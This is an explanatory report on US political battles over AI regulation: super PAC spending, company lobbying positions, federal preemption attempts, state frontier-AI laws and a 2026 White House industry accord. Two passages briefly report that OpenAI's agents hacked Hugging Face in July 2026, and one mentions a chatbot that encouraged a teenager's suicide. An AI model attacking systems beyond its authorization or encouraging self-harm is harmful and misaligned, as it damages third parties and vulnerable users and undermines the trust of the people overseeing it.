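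| Alliance for a Better Future | For binding rules | Safeguards for children, workers and creators | Conservative family and policy groups | Ads and lobbying |
| Religious leaders such as Pope Leo XIV | For limits in general | Protection of human dignity and work | Their churches | Speeches and teaching |
| Future of Life Institute, Pause AI | For a ban or pause | No superintelligence until it is safe, or a pause in AI development | Donors | Open letters and protests |
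| Leading the Future | Against state rules | One national framework that gives developers more freedom | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, other investors | Super PACs for both parties, and a nonprofit |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against state rules | The same | Its own partners | Funding Leading the Future, lobbying |
| Meta's state-level super PACs | Against strict state rules | Lenient state laws | Meta | Spending on state elections |
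| Allies in the White House and Congress | Against state rules | Preemption of state laws on AI development | President Trump and some members of Congress | Executive orders and bills |

### The campaign for binding rules

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future appeared. Public First centers on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can campaign on issues without naming its donors. The network also has three super PACs, one supporting Democrats, one supporting Republicans, and one supporting both.

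Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the public can't trace the money past the nonprofit's name. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, the nonprofit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the network's largest known donor. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing its share to at most 40%. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile from a project that tracks political spending, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, which seems exaggerated given the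 group's own totals. Most of the other donors remain anonymous.

Six Anthropic employees also gave the super PACs a total of $3.15 million of their own money, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The project lists this money under the company's name.

Anthropic says that Public First Action can't use either of the company's gifts to influence elections. This condition may do little to limit the nonprofit's election spending. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $40 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that and move the other donors' money to elections. The condition limits election spending only if the nonprofit would otherwise have spent less than $40 million on education.

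When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) listed four policies that the group would promote:

- transparency requirements for frontier developers
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First also wants to make politicians less afraid of supporting such rules. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they could discuss AI policy without the "Death Star" coming to destroy them (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*). The group announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton (Washington Examiner, *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*).

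Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which commissioned two of the Republican polls discussed earlier. ARI says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it takes no money from for-profit corporations. It names philanthropic funders such as Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, and its ten principles include avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Carson therefore leads a group that refuses corporate money and co-founded another that has accepted $40 million from an AI company. This isn't improper, but the two groups aren't independent sources for a legislator who hears from both.

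Stewart also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The institute's *America First AI Agenda* rejects accelerating AI without guardrails as a "failing approach" and warns about AI companions for children, job losses and the erosion of human dignity. Trump opposes slowing AI down, but evidently not everyone on his side considers the matter settled.

Left-wing campaigners for AI rules talk more about who holds power. Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two progressive organizers, launched the Guardrails Alliance with support from tech workers and labor unions. Thomas said its purpose was to stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, according to Blavity. The alliance had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future had about 80 times as much.

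Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who called for more regulation. After the election it began a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, Nicholas Riccardi reported in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Unions sometimes endorse safety bills, as the actors' union did with SB 1047, but their main concerns are jobs and pay.

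Concern about child safety has brought conservatives who might otherwise oppose regulation into the campaign for binding rules. The Alliance for a Better Future (ABF) grew out of earlier campaigns to protect children online and planned to spend at least $10 million in its first year. Its policy council includes the Family Policy Alliance and the Heritage Foundation, according to Fox News. In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, ABF says lawmakers should put the interests of children, workers and creators first. A law requiring chatbots to check users' ages would meet part of that demand, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

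Religious leaders have mostly made a moral case for limits on AI. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals who had just elected him that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor. He had chosen his name partly in honor of Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights during the industrial revolution. His predecessor, Francis, was more specific in 2023, calling for a binding international treaty on AI.

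Other groups want AI development to stop, at least temporarily. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter described it. These campaigners often support testing and disclosure too, but as steps toward a stricter policy. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) is closer to the middle position and told a House committee that it wants innovation tied to "enforceable safeguards".

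### Leading the Future and its allies

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had worked for Fairshake.

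Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without disclosing its donors, so both networks keep part of their funding secret.

The Leading the Future network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million in its filings, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Part of the difference may be money that went to affiliates or that donors had only promised. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in total.

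The network says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and the politicians who support those policies. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the network's positions at launch mostly matched those of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. Trump then pursued the same goal with an executive order against "burdensome" state laws.

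Meta concentrates on the states. Urwin reported in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that Meta created one super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, to fight strict AI laws elsewhere. Meta executives run the California one, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. With Meta as its only corporate donor, a super PAC can pursue the company's aims without the disagreements that might arise among donors to Leading the Future.

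### The case against state rules

The best argument against state AI laws is that they affect people who had no say in them. A developer normally releases the same model across the country. If California requires a test that delays a model by three months, people in Ohio wait too, although they can't vote for California's legislators. When fifty states make rules, the strictest rule on each subject can become the national rule, and no legislature will have considered whether the combination makes sense.

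In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It noted that states were considering about 1,000 AI bills and asked him to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with state-by-state regulations.

The main state laws on frontier AI don't conflict as much as this suggests. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both by meeting the shorter deadline. The laws would conflict only if one state banned something that another required. Still, every new law brings its own definitions and regulator, so costs rise even when the laws are compatible.

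Those costs fall hardest on small firms. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would cost 1% of revenue at a company with sales of $500 million, but only 0.01% at one with sales of $50 billion. SB 53 deals with this by requiring only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. An opponent could reply that a later legislature might lower the threshold, that startups hope to grow past it, and that laws on how businesses use AI often reach much smaller companies.

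Opponents of binding rules argue that American rules can slow only American companies. If Chinese developers keep going, they say, the same dangerous systems will still appear, but under a government Americans can't vote out. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that its opponents would "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". The argument is stronger against requiring approval for every model than against requiring disclosure. Supporters of safety rules also worry about China, but many, including Anthropic, want to keep the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

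These arguments are persuasive against fifty separate state laws, but less so against a single federal law that covers only the largest developers. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, so it could prove its critics wrong by supporting a federal bill that would bind frontier developers. A deadlock in Congress would leave the state laws it dislikes in force.

### AI companies on both sides

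AI companies spend heavily on lobbying as well as on elections. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. That is nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on the whole midterm campaign. The companies don't all want the same thing, and some have changed their positions.

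Anthropic has asked for stricter rules as its models have improved. In February 2026 it emphasized transparency, but by July, Anthropic (2026) considered that insufficient and wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and eventually have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wanted to require developers to test such models and submit the results to independent evaluation.

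OpenAI changed its position more. It supported the moratorium on state AI laws and then lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, proposed a federal framework based on the laws that California, New York and Illinois had adopted or advanced. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states converge on similar rules and Congress later makes them national. In August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

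In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He attributed OpenAI's support for some bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The company also had other reasons, since its own agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

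Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a group that attacked the kind of law OpenAI now praised. In an early ad, the group warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork". Lehane's post lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. Brockman gave the money personally, so both positions could be sincere, but a legislator might reasonably wonder which position OpenAI would defend in private.

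OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations, especially after Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). This shows that employees can influence an executive's political spending, but Brockman may have stopped because of the distraction and not because he changed his mind about regulation.

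Google is also hard to place on one side. It joined Meta in funding a super PAC for California's legislative races, while Google employees donated to Public First.

In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. The letter drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,300. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter.

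The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if it became necessary. They didn't ask for a pause or propose a specific law that would bind their own employers. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies fear moving too fast, but weaker evidence that they would support any particular rule.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in how regulations win support, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they considered drinking immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could justify the ban in the Baptists' terms while pleasing the bootleggers.

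The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even like each other. Yandle argued that a rule is more likely to pass and last when it has both a moral case and supporters who profit from it. He also argued that the details of a rule can show who benefits. For example, owners of old factories could gain from a pollution law that was stricter for new factories.

Safety researchers, parents' groups and churches appear to support AI rules on moral grounds, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are accused of supporting them for profit. Many Americans suspect that AI companies propose rules designed to benefit themselves.

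One criticism of binding rules is that expensive requirements would keep competitors out. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, said that similar requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to more developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His criticism is somewhat more credible because his company specializes in AI control systems and might gain customers from stricter rules. He also said that the safeguards might be necessary even if they create a moat.

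Another version concerns cheap competitors. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rivals can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models and that it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business from imitators. Anthropic says its concern is that authoritarian governments could gain powerful models, and that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight ones.

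The companies mainly reply that the proposed rules would bind them and exempt small competitors. Anthropic wrote in February that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This answers the charge about startups fairly well. Anthropic's most important competitors are OpenAI, Google and Meta, and hiring a few hundred safety staff would not put any of them out of business.

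It doesn't completely answer the charge, because rules can help one large company against another. If Anthropic already runs most of the tests that a law would require, it could comply with little extra work, while the law could force a less careful rival to delay its next model. Anthropic would have the same advantage if it had started testing only because it cared about safety, so the advantage isn't evidence about its motives.

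Companies may also want binding rules because slowing down alone would put any of them at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose six months of extra testing would cost a company $1 billion if its rivals did the same, but $10 billion if they didn't and took its customers. A company that considered the added safety worth $3 billion would support a law that made everyone test, but wouldn't test alone. So a company can sincerely ask for a rule it doesn't yet follow.

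Yandle's account also applies to opponents of regulation. Leading the Future makes a moral case about startups and China, and Andreessen Horowitz would profit if the companies it invests in faced fewer rules. Bores told NOTUS that $100 million of election spending was like a venture capital investment for people whose returns "could be trillions". His opponents could still be right about startups and China, as Anthropic could be about catastrophic risk.

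### Telling sincere support from self-interest

A company's motives help predict what it will do when officials write the details of a safety rule, or when following the rule starts to cost it money, though they don't determine whether the rule is good. A company that cares only about its reputation, for example, has no reason to support the rule once the public stops paying attention.

Companies' actions while a bill can still fail are the most useful evidence of what they want. OpenAI formally endorsed its four California bills on September 9, after the legislature had passed all four. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day. An endorsement that late carries little risk for a company because it can no longer change a legislator's vote. In the same post, Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned but didn't name a federal bill that OpenAI supported. Supporting a named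 bill, with its penalties, months before the vote would be much stronger evidence.

It would also help to compare what companies say in public with what they ask legislators to change. A company could praise independent audits in a blog post and then lobby for an amendment that would let it choose its own auditor. Legislatures could publish the amendments companies request, which would make such contradictions easy to find.

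A company that sincerely supports binding rules should sometimes support ones that hurt it more than its competitors. A government power to block dangerous models is a good test, because it would probably be used first against the company with the most capable model. Anthropic's support for such a power is therefore evidence of its sincerity. But the power doesn't exist yet, so supporting it hasn't hurt Anthropic so far. A better test would be whether Anthropic still defended the power after the government used it to block one of the company's own models.

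Personal donations are harder to interpret. The Anthropic researcher who gave $999,900 to the Public First network gave up far more than someone who signs a letter. But if he owns shares in Anthropic, a law that helped the company could make him richer. Donations would be more convincing from people whose companies would lose from the same law, especially if they held shares in those companies.

If Leading the Future mainly objects to conflicting state laws, it should welcome a national law with duties as strict as California's. If it opposes such a law too, it probably objects mainly to the duties themselves.

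## How does public support turn into law, and where does it stall?

Public support for AI rules has helped stop bills in Congress, but it has not produced a comprehensive federal law. In 2025, a broad coalition defeated two attempts to override state AI laws. Its members have since failed to agree on what Congress should pass instead, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from a few states.

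### The ten-year freeze

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. Few people had noticed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no, as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. With a margin that small, a no vote from her could have defeated the bill that day.

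Opponents of the freeze had different reasons. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported "American AI dominance" but opposed taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Musicians feared losing protections such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Child-safety groups wanted states to keep regulating chatbots.

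Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that the state had just passed AI rules to protect children and that its legislature would not meet again for two years. Unions, left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders, populists such as Steve Bannon, and safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also joined the fight.

The Senate's version was softer. It let states regulate AI, but they risked losing federal broadband money if they did. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) put the word "choice" in quotation marks when describing this arrangement. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republicans voting with the Democrats could remove the provision. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled.

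Ted Cruz of Texas, who backed the freeze, then offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year freeze with some exemptions as a compromise. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the freeze altogether, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

That margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the freeze. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Once its supporters knew they had lost, they gained nothing by going on record for an unpopular provision. The outcome depended on the votes of a handful of Republicans.

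### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Congress passes it every year, so members often attach proposals that might fail on their own. In *Deciding Our AI Future*, the Institute for Family Studies objected that the text of Scalise's proposal was not public.

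The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in the House, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption provision. It pointed out that 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year. Republican governors and attorneys general also objected again, and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

Trump's executive order, signed on December 11, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

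The order could not cancel those laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the laws. The Justice Department's lawsuits can succeed only if a judge finds that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

But the administration can influence states without winning in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once under pressure from businesses.

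In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary can't show that his position on AI won him votes, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

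### Polling on preemption

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank that campaigned against preemption, provided much of the polling on the issue. It ran three surveys with the polling firm YouGov in 2025.

In June, the Institute for Family Studies reported that 55% of 763 people who had voted in 2024 opposed the freeze, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported that in November, 57% opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI rules and 19% supported it.

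The November question combined two issues, since someone could favor a national AI standard and still dislike putting one in a military bill. It also didn't offer a federal law to replace the state ones, and polls that did found much higher support for a single standard. Still, IFS was not alone in finding opposition. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, from the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found that 59% opposed the ten-year freeze and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

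The best evidence on whether this could cost a politician votes comes from Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. IFS surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, concentrating on Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan alongside a national sample. Each respondent read about one candidate, whose party and position on AI a computer had picked at random, then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The candidate supported one of three things:

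- making AI companies liable for harms to children
- limiting state regulation of AI
- faster permits for power plants that supply data centers.

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, including among Republican-aligned voters. In the states where he did worst, Republican-aligned voters favored Republican candidates who supported preemption, and nationally these voters were about neutral.

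A red-state penalty would matter, because Republicans there often fear a primary challenger more than a Democrat. But Toscano and Stone sorted the states into three groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so the pattern could be partly due to chance. The samples are also fairly small, with about 1,000 respondents for each of the six combinations of party and position, before any division by the respondent's own politics or state. AI was also the only issue on which respondents judged the candidate.

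The neutral national result also complicates the institute's claim of "overwhelming bipartisan opposition". Many Republicans who tell pollsters they oppose preemption apparently wouldn't hold it against a Republican candidate for supporting it.

Campaigners timed these polls for legislators. IFS published the first six days before the Senate vote and the third while Scalise was seeking support. *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), an IFS article in American Thinker, used the results and the 99–1 vote to argue that Trump's own voters understood the risks of getting AI policy wrong. Republicans who already disliked preemption could use the polls to oppose the White House while claiming to represent its supporters.

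The polls probably didn't create that opposition. The attorneys general objected in May 2025, before IFS had published any poll on the freeze. In the statements Woolf quotes, Greene, Paxton and the governors appeal to states' rights or children's safety and don't mention polls. Bannon's pressure on Blackburn's office seems to have mattered more than any survey, though it might have had less effect if voters had liked the freeze.

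### Where federal law stands in December 2026

In 2026, supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws offered more in exchange for it. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4 combined audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

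The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, dropped the general freeze. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, so the narrower ban would still block the rules safety groups care most about. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

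| Date | Federal move | What it would do to state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Freeze them for ten years | Senate removed the freeze |
| November–December 2025 | Defense bill | Preempt them, in a text never made public | Congress left it out |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Sue states and withhold some broadband money | In force, but overrides no state law by itself |
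| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | Stop states from regulating AI development | A request to Congress |
| June 4, 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Freeze laws on AI development for three years | The FRONTIER Act took its place |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat some, such as Colorado's 2024 law, as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | A proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties on developers in three areas | Pending, and Trahan is rewriting it |

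Congress has not preempted state AI laws or passed binding rules for frontier developers. It has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. The FRONTIER Act, like any bill still pending then, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January and will have to be reintroduced.

The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Democrats are also planning bills on independent safety assessments, company liability and data centers' electricity costs, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

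Those majorities aren't enough to pass a federal AI law over Trump's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, that would mean 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Why popular rules are easy to block

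The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) why some popular rules rarely pass. He classified policies by whether their benefits and costs are spread over many people or concentrated on a few.

| Wilson's term | Who gains | Who pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian politics | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | Tax-funded retraining for any worker |
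| Client politics | A few | Almost everyone | A subsidy for chip factories |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few others | Making AI companies pay authors for their work |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Almost everyone | A few | Mandatory tests for frontier models |

Suppose a testing law would be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults and would cost five developers $200 million each. The public would gain $2.6 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the law would be worth passing. But nobody would spend a day lobbying to gain $10, while each company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and save $200 million if that defeated the bill.

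The companies also have the easier task. A federal bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of those points without convincing the public that testing is a bad idea. In Utah, a letter to one Senate leader may have been enough to stop a bill.

Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a skilled politician or campaigner, whom he called an entrepreneur, roused the public, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, after General Motors admitted hiring investigators to look into his private life.

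By this account, the ten-year freeze was harder to pass than it first appeared, because the harm was concentrated as well as the benefits. It would have benefited a few companies, and most people would barely have noticed the harm. But governors, attorneys general and state legislators would have lost power, musicians would have lost legal protection, and child-safety groups would have lost years of work. These people knew what they stood to lose, and many already had lawyers, staff and contacts in Congress.

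Opponents of the freeze also had an advantage that industry usually has, because they only had to block a change in the law. The freeze's supporters needed a majority for a specific text, as Democrats and safety groups do when they try to pass federal rules.

### A coalition that agreed on what to stop

Senators can vote against the same bill for different reasons. Suppose 60 of them oppose a freeze on state AI laws, 20 to protect state power, 20 to protect children, and 20 to keep audits of frontier models possible. If the senators who want audits then propose a federal audit law that overrides state audit rules, those protecting state power have a reason to oppose it, and those protecting children may see too little in it to justify a fight with the president.

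Real members of the coalition disagree in much the same way. Paxton wants Texas to keep its "light touch" on AI while protecting children. The progressive caucus also wants to protect civil rights and consumers. Fiefia would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to states. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, Keith reported.

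Blackburn is the clearest example. Six months after she led the vote to remove the freeze, she had a large federal AI bill of her own. Toscano and Stone note that its full title promised to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos". She had opposed a freeze that put nothing in place of state laws, but that didn't mean she wanted states to keep their power permanently.

Industry isn't fully united either, but its main trade groups can name a common goal. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. His group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends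 heavily on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The changes to the FRONTIER Act show how hard it is to trade federal safety rules for preemption, the "grand bargain" that Leicht described. A broad freeze on state laws loses the support of Democrats and state officials, while a federal minimum that states can exceed takes away much of what industry wanted. The bill's supporters need a compromise between the two that can pass Congress and that the president will sign.

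### What the states passed

State legislatures have been more productive, partly because one party controls both chambers and the governor's office in many states. Even in those states, the frontier AI bills became milder before they were signed.

California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in their report they favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

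California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require audits or ban risky releases. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Californians favored AI rules in both years, so public opinion can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. SB 53 cost companies less than the failed bill would have, and they were no longer united, with Anthropic endorsing it and OpenAI lobbying against it. In Wilson's terms, Wiener reduced the concentrated costs and divided the companies that would bear them.

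New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or reject it, and won changes. She signed it in December, despite Trump's executive order days earlier, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

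Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had lost a similar requirement when SB 1047 failed. The Illinois requirement probably became possible partly because the largest developers already had to prepare safety documents for California and New York, so having someone check them was a smaller step.

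No catastrophe prompted these laws. California and New York acted long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Incidents involving children have had more influence so far. In September 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him, testified before Congress. The progressive caucus cited teenage suicides when it opposed preemption that autumn. Such cases also brought conservatives into the opposition, and they helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI in general, including frontier models.

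Polls probably mattered mainly because they showed politicians that supporting a bill was politically safe. Lobbying had a more visible effect on what the bills required. That would explain why states have passed disclosure rules more readily than limits on release, even though large majorities support both in polls.

### The White House accord

After the Hugging Face attack and growing public concern, the federal government chose voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

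Trump called the industry accord "morally binding". Earlier that day, he had said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

On paper, the accord's external audits resemble those in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, and they cover more leading companies than a single company's promise would. But if an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, nothing forces the company to fix them or delay a model. The companies had also already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord.

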